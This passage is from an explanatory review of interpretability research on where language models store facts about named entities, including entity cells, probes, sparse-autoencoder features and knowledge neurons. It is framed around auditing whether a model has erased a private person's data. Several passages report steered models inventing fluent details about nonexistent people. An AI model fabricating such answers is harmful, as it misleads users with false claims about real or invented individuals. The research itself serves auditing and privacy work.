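Starting from the average state also helps, because that state already represents a generic entity and the cell only has to move it toward a particular one. Yona and colleagues say that they are not reconstructing an entity from a single neuron.

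Scoring by first token is also ambiguous, because activating Obama's cell might raise the probability of every word the model associates with him, including "Michelle", whether or not the question concerns his spouse. The researchers mention this priming as a possible problem. They could test for it by asking many questions about each entity and checking whether the answer changes with the question.

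The experiment includes very few comparisons between questions about the same entity. The 79 entities are apparently those with at least one question that the model could answer. With 109 answerable questions in total and at most two per entity, only 30 entities can have had two. A hub has to serve questions about many attributes, and even those 30 entities were tested on only two questions each. The search for the neurons used varied attributes, but it shows only that a neuron fires for them, not that the model needs it to answer.

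### Who has a cell

An entity's cell passed the injection test if it restored the answer's probability to at least 30% of its value with the real name and beat both controls by at least five percentage points on the same scale. Of the 131 trustworthy cells, 75 passed. Of the initial 200 famous entities, 66% had a cell that passed the suppression test and 38% had one that passed both tests.

Cells passed the suppression test for 26 of the 48 people (54%) and 56 of the 82 locations (68%). The lower rate for people is discouraging for privacy audits, which mostly concern people. Cells failed even for famous people such as George Washington, Elizabeth II, Mark Twain and Johann Sebastian Bach. The model surely knows a good deal about Washington, so the lack of a reliable cell is little indication of how much a model knows about someone.

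Coverage is probably worse for obscure people. Yona and colleagues report higher coverage for more popular entities, and they chose all 200 of their entities for popularity. The number of neurons also limits how many entities can have one to themselves. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) gives the general argument that a network with fewer neurons than independent concepts cannot represent each concept separately, without overlap. Networks therefore often spread one concept over several neurons and use one neuron for several concepts.

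The first six layers of Qwen2.5-7B contain a little over 110,000 MLP neurons, which also handle grammar, ordinary vocabulary and other tasks. A model trained on text about millions of people cannot give each of them a separate neuron there. It may still have learned facts about them, since the frontier models that Calderon and colleagues tested encoded obscure facts nearly as often as popular ones. If only famous subjects have entity cells, an audit based on those cells would miss most of the people likely to ask for erasure.

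### Shared neurons and grandmother cells

The full list of cells gives a rough test of selectivity by showing which entities share a top neuron and would therefore be hard to audit separately. Only three pairs among the 200 entities share one: Japan and the Empire of Japan, Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, and Troy and Helen of Troy.

The researchers measured activations at the last word of each name, and both names in each pair end with the same word. The neuron may therefore respond to the word "Troy" as much as to the city or to Helen. It passed the suppression test for Troy but not for Helen of Troy, which suggests that reversing it affects the city more. Names with the same last word don't always share a cell, since the top neurons for Mexico and New Mexico are in different layers.

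If the neuron the auditor identified for Ilse Marwick responds to her surname rather than to her specifically, it will also fire for her brother Callum. Disabling it could then stop the model from recalling facts about him too.

The list records only the top neuron for each of 200 entities, so it can't show everything a cell responds to. Madrid's cell might also fire for Real Madrid or for a street in another city. A natural next step would be to measure the cells' activity on ordinary text, as the Google DeepMind team did with its baseball neuron.

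Neuroscientists have faced the same problem with the idea that inspired the term. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the neuroscientist Lettvin proposed in the 1960s that some brain cells respond to a picture of a familiar person, such as one's grandmother. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a strict definition from Bowers, under which such a cell stands for one familiar thing and does not directly help to represent anything else.

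Researchers later found cells that come close to this in people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate their seizures. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers find these "concept cells" by showing a patient about 100 pictures, six times each. A concept cell may respond to different photographs of a person and to the person's written or spoken name, much as the Obama neuron in Qwen2.5-7B responds to different spellings.

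Concept cells can also respond to more than one person. The best-known one responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, but also to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. Rey and colleagues recorded a cell that responded to both Prince William and Kate Middleton a few weeks before their wedding. These overlaps follow associations between people, whereas the three overlaps in Qwen2.5-7B follow shared words.

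Researchers disagree about whether concept cells are grandmother cells. Barwich, in *The Value of Failure in Science*, quotes a report that Quian Quiroga, whose recordings revealed the highly selective cells, does not consider them grandmother cells as people first imagined them. A commentary on the paper replies that the definitions are essentially identical. An auditor can use the strict definition as a standard without settling this dispute, because a cell that also helps to represent Callum Marwick can't provide a clean record of what the model knows about Ilse. Testing with 100 pictures or 200 entities isn't enough to rule out that kind of overlap.

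### Other models

Training a model to follow instructions changed its cells very little. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had the same top neuron as the base model for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 of its cells passed the suppression test. If this holds more widely, an auditor could find a cell in a base model and look for it in the chat version that people use.

Results in the newer Qwen3-8B were weaker. The top neurons were again in early layers, but only 42 entities qualified for the injection test. To qualify, an entity's cell had to pass the suppression test, and the model had to be able to answer a question about the entity when given its real name. Injecting the right cell still worked better than the controls, but less consistently. For suppression, the comparison between Obama and Trump was too noisy to illustrate the effect well, so the researchers used London and Paris instead, which showed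 a clearer difference.

Outside the Qwen family, far fewer cells passed:

| Model | Entities tested | Passed suppression | Passed both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 200 | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 200 | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 200 | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 200 | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 200 | 40 | 5 |

OLMo-7B comes closest to Qwen2.5-7B in one respect, because 62% of its cells that passed suppression also passed injection, a slightly higher share than in Qwen2.5-7B. But reversing a cell in OLMo also reduced recall of the control entity, so its cells may be less selective. In the four non-Qwen models, the top neuron stayed the same in only 30–50% of attempts when the form of a name changed.

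Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data may explain the gap. Their method could also be missing entities that several weaker neurons identify together, because it ranks neurons one at a time. In their tracing results, Choe and colleagues found that early attention mattered more than early MLPs in Qwen models, which is puzzling because these models have the clearest single MLP neurons. Attention may gather the parts of a name so that an MLP neuron can recognize the whole, but nobody has tested that explanation on entity cells.

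No independent team appears to have published a replication since April 2026. The closest comparison is a search by Shilov and colleagues, who ran ten million varied prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and identified groups of neurons from the data rather than starting with chosen entities. Groups of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer for 10.3% of new prompts. An automated classification labeled most of the groups as handling common phrases or suppressing particular words, and only 3.7% as involving retrieval or computation.

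This doesn't count against entity cells, because Shilov and colleagues examined neurons only at the last token of each prompt. In "The spouse of Barack Obama is", they would have missed any neuron that acts at "Obama". They also caution that a behavior may depend on a small group of neurons even if their search didn't find that group. But their results suggest that an auditor should look for small groups as well as single cells, especially in Llama models, where few single cells passed both tests.

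### An address, not a list

Yona and colleagues prefer to interpret a cell as an address that later parts of the network use to look up the facts. The position of Obama's cell supports this, since it is in layer 2 and leaves 25 more layers to look up his wife or his birthplace. The consistent response to different spellings also fits, since an address should depend on the person and not on how the name is written.

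Alternatively, the cell's output vector could contain several facts at once, with attention later picking out the one needed to answer the question. Suppression and injection would give similar results in either case. To tell the two apart, a researcher could activate the cell while switching off the MLPs in later layers. If those MLPs hold the facts, the answers should disappear.

A small additional experiment shows that a single cell offers little control over individual facts. A neuron has only one number to adjust, its activation, so turning it up or down affects everything that depends on it. To change only the model's answer about Obama's wife, the researchers searched for a whole vector to add to the model's state at his name, in the cell's layer, instead of adjusting his cell. The search favored a different answer on four prompts about his wife and penalized changes to six other facts,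 including his birthplace and political party. The researchers present this as a single illustrative case.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar theory from neuroscience, in which the hippocampus works like an index, linking information held across the cortex so that a partial cue can bring back a whole memory. The paper warns that a component of a brain or a language model may help to retrieve a memory without storing all of it. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) describes concept cells as building blocks of memory for experiences, and contrasts them with the more distributed representations that support general knowledge in the neocortex. The analogy shows that a highly selective cell need not contain the facts about its subject, but it is not evidence about Qwen2.5-7B.

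If entity cells are addresses, an auditor who found Marwick's cell would learn that the model distinguishes her from other people, and perhaps which spellings of her name it recognizes. To learn what the model knows about her, the auditor would still need to ask it questions or read the states that later layers produce.

The injection experiment suggests a way to detect whether a developer disabled Marwick's cell but left the facts in later layers. An evaluator with a copy of the model from before the deletion could record what Marwick's cell wrote to the residual stream and add the same vector to the altered model. If the model then recalled the fine, and a control vector from someone else's cell did not have the same effect, the fact must have survived. Failure to recall it would be much weaker evidence that the fact was gone, because even in the unaltered Qwen2.5-7B, with the strength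 tuned for each entity, injection failed on more than a third of the questions that the model could answer when it saw the name.

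## What can be read from a model's internal state at a name

An auditor can try to read facts about a subject from the model's internal state at the last token of the subject's name, where Geva and colleagues found many of the subject's attributes. Researchers have been more successful at estimating how much a model knows about a subject than at reading out what it knows.

### Estimating how much a model knows

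In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) tried to predict how well a model would answer questions about an entity by examining how it processes the entity's name. They used a probe, a small predictor trained on a model's internal states without changing the model, and called it KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of ENtities).

They give the model a neutral prompt such as "This document describes Napoleon" and record the state at the last token of the name in three neighboring layers, about three-quarters of the way through the network. They rescale each number to lie between 0 and 1 and average the three vectors into one, z. The prediction is

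predicted accuracy = σ(θ · z),

where θ holds one trained weight for each entry in z, and σ is a function that squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

To train θ, the researchers measured each model's accuracy on 3,472 subjects from PopQA, asking an average of 5.3 questions about each subject. Pythia 12B, for example, answered 8 of 12 questions about George Washington correctly, so its training target for him was 0.67. They trained θ on 65% of the subjects by minimizing the squared difference between prediction and target, and kept 20% for the final test.

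Across six models with up to 13 billion parameters, the predictions for the test subjects correlated with the models' real accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68. Views of the subject's Wikipedia page correlated at only 0.25 to 0.32, so the probe picks up more than fame. Probes trained to predict the share of correct claims in a generated biography had slightly higher correlations, from 0.66 to 0.77.

A correlation of 0.64 accounts for about 41% of the variation between subjects. Some of the rest is probably noise in the targets, since luck can easily move a subject's accuracy by 20 percentage points when there are only five questions. But KEEN also tends to score subjects too high when the model knows little about them and too low when it knows a lot. It would probably overstate the model's knowledge of a private person like Ilse Marwick.

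Gottesman and Geva also checked whether the KEEN score reflects changes in a model. They retrained LLaMA2 7B separately on Wikipedia paragraphs about each of 20 subjects. On average, accuracy on the chosen subject rose by 0.16 and its KEEN score by 0.18. Accuracy on other subjects fell, as often happens when a model learns something new, but their KEEN scores hardly changed.

This could mean that the probe had missed the forgetting, or that the model still held the information but had stopped using it. To find out, the researchers picked 85 subjects whose accuracy had fallen, from 0.50 to 0.24 on average, while their probe scores had stayed about the same. They copied the states at the subject's name from an intermediate layer into the second-to-last layer, bypassing most of the later layers. Accuracy returned to within about one percentage point of its original average. The later layers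 had apparently been suppressing information that was still present at the name.

If the model no longer answers questions about Marwick but her KEEN score is as high as before, an auditor checking a deletion has a reason to look further. However, the forgetting in this experiment was a side effect of other training, and deliberate unlearning might also change the states at the name. The researchers also chose the 85 subjects because their scores had not fallen, so the experiment doesn't show how often a high score correctly indicates retained knowledge when the model's answers are wrong.

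### Features for known and unknown entities

KEEN's score comes from a probe that researchers added, but models also seem to have their own signals for whether they recognize a name. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) searched for these signals with sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that rewrite a state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each vector is called a "feature" and ideally stands for one recognizable property.

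The researchers asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labeled an entity "known" if the model got at least two attributes right and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They then scored each feature as

(share of known names on which it is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active),

and reversed the sign to find features for unknown names. Many features scored well on one type of entity, so they chose the ones whose worst score across the four types was highest.

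In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the best features were in the middle layers, starting around layer 9. One fires on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the nonexistent Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". A single extra letter in Jordan's name was enough to change which feature fired, whereas most misspellings of Obama in Qwen2.5-7B led to the same entity cell. The models differ, but the contrast suggests that an auditor should test how a feature responds to misspellings before relying on it.

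To see whether the features affect behavior, Ferrando and colleagues added a feature's vector d to the residual stream x at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message:

new x = x + αd.

The experiments used the chat version of each model, which sometimes declines to answer questions about people or things it doesn't recognize. With the "unknown" feature added, Gemma 2 2B refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it also refused a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals. Adding the "known" feature reduced them only slightly, but it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The added vectors were also very large, around twice the length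 of the residual stream vector.

The "unknown" feature seems to work by interfering with recall. When the researchers added it, the attention heads that normally extract a subject's attributes paid less attention to the name, even when the model knew the subject well. A refusal to discuss Marwick is weak evidence that the model has no facts about her, because this feature could be blocking them. An auditor could suppress the feature and ask again, but would have to check the answers against an independent source, since the same kind of intervention also produces made-up answers.

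The labels leave some doubt about what the features detect, because a model can fail every question about an entity it has learned about. Calderon and colleagues showed this for obscure subjects. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) avoids this problem by searching the training text and choosing names that never appear in it.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) extended both lines of work to twelve chat models and 1,440 Polish names, 240 of them invented. The probe read the model's internal state at the end of a question such as "Who is X?". In the largest model from each of four families, it ranked a randomly chosen real name above an invented one 86–93% of the time. A classifier given only the spelling reached 79%, so part of the signal may come from spelling.

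In models adapted to Polish, the familiarity score also rose with the popularity of the person or place, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.57. In Gemma-4 and Qwen3, the correlation was at most 0.11. Further training on Polish text seems to cause the difference, because in one model it raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 without changing the architecture. The same score can therefore mean different things in different models.

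Brzezinka cautions that a model can recognize that an entity exists without having any usable facts about it. The probe separated real names from invented ones in Qwen3-14B with 86% success, but only 16% of the model's answers about the most popular tenth of the entities were correct.

Of the four largest models, only Gemma-4-12B refused to answer. It refused 52–64% of the time for real people, depending on their profession, and 3% of the time for cities, so the refusals seem to reflect a policy of caution about people more than ignorance. Subtracting a single familiarity direction raised its refusal rate for well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Adding the direction lowered the rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote a fluent answer about every one of them.

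A model can draw on what it knows about a subject and still give a false answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates invented answers that draw on the model's associations with the subject from those that have little to do with it. The internal states behind the first kind overlap heavily with those behind correct answers. For example, a model that associates Marwick with a court case might invent a prison sentence for her, and its internal state could look much like genuine recall. A model trained to refuse instead of inventing learned to refuse in 82% of the unrelated cases, but in only 33% of the cases based on associations.

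### Why a score can't replace a list

Suppose KEEN gives Marwick a score of 0.5, and the auditor knows that this is exactly right for the four facts the model once learned about her. The model could still know any two of the four. Three of the six possible pairs include the 2011 fine, so the auditor can't tell from the score whether the model knows about it. Gottesman and Geva make the same point about Napoleon: the probe can estimate that a model will be 55% truthful about him, but it can't detect that the model is unable to name his military academy.

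The score also depends on which questions the researchers used for training. PopQA's questions cover attributes such as birthplace, religion and parents. A model that has learned only about Marwick's fine would get all of those wrong, so an accurate KEEN score for her would be zero.

One version of KEEN comes a little closer to showing what the model knows about a subject. It converts the state into scores over the model's vocabulary, as Geva and colleagues did, and trains the probe on those scores. In Pythia 12B, high scores for tokens such as "Senator" and "Players" raise the predicted accuracy, while high scores for fragments such as "lys" and "imi" lower it. Subjects with high "Senator" scores tend to be political figures the model knows more about than average. But as with the tokens for Sukarno, some reflect only associations. For example, Chelsea Clinton has a high "Senator" score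 but has never been a senator.

### Reading one attribute at a time

Methods that extract facts from a state do exist. The best known comes from *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), which reports that a simple formula can approximate how models recall some relations. If s is the state at the subject's name and o is the state that leads to the answer, then

o ≈ W s + b,

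where the matrix W and the vector b depend on the relation but not on the subject. The formula for "plays the instrument" should turn the state for Miles Davis into one for "trumpet", and the state for the tuba player Carol Jantsch into one for "tuba". The researchers calculate W and b from prompts that state the relation, by measuring how the model's output state responds to small changes in s.

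Researchers can also train such a formula on examples. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes separate linear probes for each relation, tested on subjects that were not in the training data. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. At the best layer, averaged over models, it was 0.69 for people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. The score for people is encouraging for an auditor who wants to know Marwick's birthplace or occupation.

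Patching lets an auditor read attributes without training anything. *Patchscopes* (2024) describes copying a state into a different prompt and letting the model continue. An auditor could copy the state at "Marwick" over the X in "The birthplace of X is" and read the model's continuation. In twelve attribute-reading tasks, the method was clearly more accurate than a trained probe in six and about as accurate in another five. It did worse mainly in later layers, where the state may already be shifting toward predicting the next word.

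Like causal tracing, these methods find only what the auditor looks for, because the auditor must first specify the relation, either by choosing W and b or in the prompt. An auditor could be more systematic by testing every relation in a database like Wikidata, but few databases have an entry for "fined by a court in", and training a probe for it would require many other people with known fines. A linear formula also returns an answer for any state, so it will produce a birthplace for Marwick even if the model never learned one. The auditor therefore needs to know how often it does this for invented people.

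A vaguer prompt, such as "Tell me about X", would avoid naming a relation, but the model's answer would determine which facts came up, so the auditor would be back to listing knowledge by asking. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) hypothesizes that a linear formula works for a relation to the extent that the attribute is prominent in the state at the name. If so, an auditor might be able to judge from the state which kinds of attributes are worth trying, though less prominent facts would still be easy to miss.

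Another problem is that the answer may not come from the state. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that neither Patchscopes nor a related method did better than a model that had no access to the state. A model that reads a state may only need to recognize the subject, and can then answer from its own weights.

This could seriously mislead an auditor checking a deletion. If the auditor takes the state at "Marwick" from the altered model and reads it with the original model, the state may still identify her even if it no longer encodes the fine, and the original model would then supply the fine itself. Gottesman and Geva reduced this risk in their recovery test by patching into the second-to-last layer, which leaves the receiving model little opportunity to retrieve facts of its own.

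Probes need similar controls when researchers use them as evidence of hidden knowledge, meaning that a model knows more than its answers reveal. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a baseline using ten features of the visible answer matched or beat probes on hidden states when models wrote their answers freely.

### Carrying a change of entity to another question

Another way to study the state at a name is to test whether it can be reused in other questions. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, swapped one entity for another in a question, recorded how the model's internal states changed, and added that change to its states on a question about a different relation. If many relations depend on the same state, the change should have a similar effect in both questions.

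In one example, the researchers replace one software name, SLIB, with another, JDeveloper, in "Which company developed SLIB?" and record the difference in the model's states halfway through the network. They then run "Which programming language is SLIB written in?" with its text unchanged, add the recorded difference at the halfway point, and run the remaining layers. For comparison, they also replace the name in the second question and run it normally. In practice, they combine the differences from two source questions and align them with the tokens of the target question.

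To compare the outcomes, they scored two answers that are true of JDeveloper: Java, its programming language, and Oracle Corporation, its developer. For the programming-language question, the contrast is

c = log P(Java) − log P(Oracle Corporation).

Replacing the name changes c by δc. The transferred difference gives a prediction of δc, and the error is the distance between the predicted and actual values. The baseline is the "no-change error", the error from predicting that the replacement has no effect.

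In the first set of 140 target questions, predicting no change gave an average error of 2.87 nats for Qwen2.5-0.5B (one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in the ratio of the two probabilities). Transferring the change from questions about the other relation reduced the error by 45%, to 1.57 nats. For Llama-3.2-1B, the reduction was 49%. In both models, transferring a change recorded from a different pair of entities gave a larger error than predicting no change, so the effect depends on which entities the researchers swapped.

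Gemma-2-2B reached only 22%, but the prompts lacked the token that normally marks the start of a text, and Gemma-2 models work poorly without it. With that token restored, the transfer removed 58–68% across three sets of entities. Results for the small Qwen and Llama models ranged from 38% to 50% on the second and third sets. On the third set, the improvement over the no-change baseline was too inconsistent to pass the planned statistical test.

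These effects are substantial and support the idea that questions about different relations use some of the same information. But they could also come from priming, where the change makes everything associated with JDeveloper more likely regardless of the question. Yona and colleagues raised this problem for entity cells.

### Shared and relation-selective effects

Chen and colleagues addressed this by splitting the effect in two. Let δc₁ be the change in the developer question, where a positive value favors Oracle Corporation, and δc₂ the change in the programming-language question, where a positive value favors Java. Then

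selective component: s = (δc₁ + δc₂) / 2

shared component: h = (δc₁ − δc₂) / 2.

The shared component is the shift toward Oracle Corporation that occurs in both questions, and the selective component is each question's shift toward its own answer.

As an invented example, suppose that replacing SLIB with JDeveloper moves the developer question 6 nats toward Oracle Corporation and the programming-language question 2 nats toward it. Then δc₁ = 6 and δc₂ = −2, so the selective component s is 2 and the shared component h is 4. Now suppose the transferred change moves both questions 4 nats toward Oracle Corporation, which predicts δc₁ = 4 and δc₂ = −4. This reproduces all of the shared component and none of the selective component. The predictions are off by 2 nats on each question, whereas predicting no change would be off by 4 nats on average, so the transferred change still removes 50% of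 the error.

A score of 45% or 49% is therefore compatible with no selective transfer whatever. The results for the first set of entities separate the two:

| Model and prompt format | Total error removed | Selective error removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, plain | 45% | 9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, plain | 49% | −11% |
| Gemma-2-2B, plain | 22% | −10% |
| Gemma-2-2B, start token restored | 68% | 36% |
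| Qwen2.5-7B, plain | 51% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, plain | 46% | 20% |

A negative value means that the transfer made the selective error worse. For the three small models in plain format, the uncertainty intervals for the selective component included zero or lay below it in all three sets of entities. The transfer mostly reproduced the shared shift. These models also had less of a selective component to reproduce, since it made up only 9–21% of the variance in the real effect.

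Larger models did better, but the evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues planned tests of the selective component for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the second and third sets of entities. Both models passed on the second set, but only Llama passed on the third. A small constant push toward each question's own answer would have passed all four tests, so the size of the effect is more informative than the passes. In these two sets, the right replacement reduced selective error by 34–36%, while the effect of a different replacement ranged from a 9% increase to a 5% reduction.

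Another experiment gave more favorable results. The researchers replaced the name in neutral prompts such as "Tell me about X", which mention no relation, and recorded how the internal state at the name changed. They then added that same change at the name in both target questions. Because the change was identical, any shift toward each question's own answer had to come from how the model processed it in that question. The selective error fell in 60 to 83 of 99 groups of questions, depending on the model. Random changes of the same size, and changes from another pair of entities, worked less well in all six models.

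Restoring the start token may explain some of the difference for Llama and Gemma. It can't explain the difference for Qwen, which doesn't use a start token, and even the smallest Qwen model passed. The two experiments also aligned the changes differently and used different statistical tests. Llama-3.2-1B had the weakest result, which would not pass after a correction for all 223 tests in the study. A change at the name seems able to help different questions reach different answers, even though the small models showed little sign of this in the main experiment.

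This doesn't settle whether the state at the name holds the facts or only an address for looking them up. The researchers added the change halfway through the network, so the remaining layers could have used it to look up Oracle Corporation or Java.

The models often failed to give the facts even when the question actually named the replacement, such as JDeveloper. Qwen2.5-0.5B's answer contained the published answer only 11% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B's did 39% of the time. The contrast measures which of two supplied answers becomes relatively more likely, and both can remain very improbable. When the models generated answers freely after a transfer, their answer exactly matched the one they gave when the question named the replacement for only 5–23% of questions.

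### Where the name stops mattering

Chen and colleagues also measured how much of a replacement's effect passes through the name's tokens at different depths. They ran the target question with the new name, then copied only the change at the name's tokens into the run with the old name. At the input, this reproduces the whole effect. Halfway through the network, it removed only 32–58% of the no-change error, depending on the model, because much of the relevant information had already moved to later tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of error removed fell from 68% a quarter of the way through to 32% at the halfway point, and to 2% shortly after.

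The route from the name to the answer also differs between model families. When the researchers blocked attention from the answer to the name in the second half of the network, changes at the name lost 85–97% of their benefit in Qwen and Llama models. In Gemma models, the changes kept more than half of their benefit, so the information must also have reached the answer through other tokens.

An auditor therefore has to choose the layer carefully. KEEN reads the state at the name three-quarters of the way through a model, late enough for many attributes to have built up. But if Llama-3.1-8B is typical, the model may no longer be using that state by then, so what the auditor reads there may have no effect on the model's output about Marwick.

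## Attribution: several neuron sets for one fact, and shared neurons for unrelated facts

An auditor can start from the model's answer, instead of the state at a name, and use attribution to find the components that produced it. Locating these components is still a standard first step before researchers edit, probe or steer a model, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. An auditor could run attribution on several facts about Ilse Marwick and look for neurons that keep appearing. But this search can miss the neurons behind a fact if the model has a backup for them, and it can return neurons that the model uses to answer questions about anyone.

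### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, introduced the method on BERT, an early 12-layer model that fills in blanked-out words. One of their facts is that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. Given "The capital of Ireland is ___", they measured how the probability of "Dublin" depends on each MLP neuron at the blank. If a neuron's normal activation is a, its score is

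score = a × ∫ P′(αa) dα, with α running from 0 to 1,

where P(x) is the probability of "Dublin" when the neuron's activation is x, and P′ is the slope of P. The method, called integrated gradients, adds up the slope as the neuron goes from off (α = 0) to its normal level (α = 1). The slope at the normal level alone could mislead, because the probability may have leveled off there even if the neuron did a lot to raise it. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps.

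The integral equals P(a) − P(0), so the score, as the formula is written, is the drop in probability from ablating that one neuron. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.45 with the neuron off (invented numbers), the score is 0.15. The score therefore shares the main weakness of ablating neurons one at a time. Versions that scale many neurons together can divide the credit differently.

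For each prompt, the researchers kept neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score. They repeated this with several wordings of the fact and kept the neurons selected for most of them, adjusting the cutoff for each relation until facts had two to five neurons on average. For the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, two neurons remained, in layers 9 and 10. Their average activation was about 6 on web sentences that state this fact, and 1.3 or lower on sentences that mention both places without stating it.

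Across 27,738 facts, Dai and colleagues found an average of 4.1 "knowledge neurons" per fact. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. These changes are relative, so a 29% fall would lower the probability of "Dublin" from 0.60 to 0.43, and "Dublin" could easily remain the model's first choice.

Knowledge neurons seem to be tied to facts more than to entities. Their average activation was 0.49 on text that mentioned both the subject and the answer, but 0.02 on text that mentioned only the subject, which is close to the level for random text. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09. Most of the pairs with different relations would also have had different subjects, so the averages can't show whether two facts about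 one subject, such as Ireland's capital and its continent, share neurons. The method examines neurons at the blank, so it would miss a hub that acts at the subject's name, as entity cells do. Like causal tracing, it also needs the right answer in advance.

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, it found one neuron for the plural words "these" and "those" and another for the singular "this" and "that". Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but also "scattered", which isn't plural but often comes before plural nouns. The neuron seems to reflect which words tend to occur together, not just a rule of grammar.

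Suppressing the grammar neurons changed which word the model preferred in at most 5.2% of cases. Niu and colleagues also cite tests on facts in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. They conclude that MLP neurons store patterns of word use rather than knowledge. However an auditor defines knowledge, finding a neuron inactive is weak evidence that the model can no longer give an answer if switching off that neuron rarely changes the answer.

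### Different neurons for different wordings

Dai's method assumes that different wordings of a fact depend on the same neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this assumption in GPT-2, LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b. They ran attribution separately on each wording and calculated

consistency = (neurons found for at least two wordings) / (neurons found for any wording).

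Suppose three questions about Marwick's birthplace give the sets {a, b, c}, {c, d, e} and {f, g}. Of the seven neurons, only c appears in more than one set, so the consistency is 1/7, or about 0.14.

The researchers called a fact inconsistent if it scored below a fixed threshold. In GPT-2, 42% of facts were inconsistent under all three attribution methods, compared with 55% in LLaMA2-7b and 77% in LLaMA3-8b. The percentages depend on the threshold, but the scores were low everywhere. In LLaMA3-8b, inconsistent facts averaged 0.03, and even consistent facts averaged less than 0.2.

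Some of this could be measurement error. All three methods are versions of integrated gradients, which *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) describes as often imprecise, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. Chen, Cao and colleagues therefore also tried erasing facts by setting the neurons' weights to zero, with higher scores meaning more successful erasure. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, zeroing the neurons found with one wording scored 0.34 for that wording but only 0.04 for the others. For consistent facts, the score for other wordings was 0.30.

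Erasing all the neurons found with any of the wordings raised the score for inconsistent facts to 0.40 but badly damaged the model. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 105%, and by 202% in GPT-2.

These results suggest that a search based on one question will find neurons for that question, and a deletion based on it may fail when someone rephrases the question. For example, Niu and colleagues used ROME, the editing method from the causal tracing experiments, to make GPT-2 XL recommend seeing a lawyer about a toothache, but the edited model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

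Chen, Cao and colleagues attribute the variation partly to attention, which seems to select which neurons the model uses. When they suppressed the strongest attention scores for a question, the neurons for that question became less active, while the neurons for other wordings hardly changed.

They also found a better way to choose neurons, by rewarding a high average score across wordings and penalizing variation, much as the search for entity cells does. Erasing these neurons scored 0.30 on other wordings of inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b and raised perplexity by only 9%. So different wordings share some useful neurons, even when the sets for individual questions hardly overlap.

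### Why removing one copy shows no loss

A model may also have several ways to produce the same answer to a question. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) reported that different subsets of a fact's knowledge neurons can perform the same function. It called these neurons "degenerate", a term from biology for different structures that can do this.

In *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024), Chen, Cao and colleagues gave a definition. If B₁, B₂ and so on are sets of neurons for one fact, the sets are degenerate if

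P(any one set active) ≈ P(all sets active)

P(no set active) is much lower,

where P is the probability of the right answer. To find such sets in GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7b, the researchers grouped each fact's knowledge neurons by how strongly their weights connect them. They kept groups that held together over a wide range of distances and gave the right answer a high enough probability when active.

The researchers then switched off some of a fact's sets in GPT-2, which lowered the answer's probability by 9.3% on average. Switching off all of them lowered it by 55.6%. For facts with two sets, the figures were 7.9% and 53%. When they grouped the neurons with a standard clustering method instead, the averages were 34% and 39%, so the contrast depends on finding the right groups.

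The researchers selected neuron sets that could produce the answer, which partly explains why removing only some of them causes little loss. The large loss from removing all of them is more informative because it shows that backups exist for some facts in two older models, though it doesn't show how common they are.

Here is an invented example. An auditor asks in what year a court fined Ilse Marwick, and neurons A and B can each supply the answer, 2011:

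| Neurons working | Probability of "2011" |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 |
| A only | 0.88 |
| B only | 0.87 |
| Neither | 0.05 |

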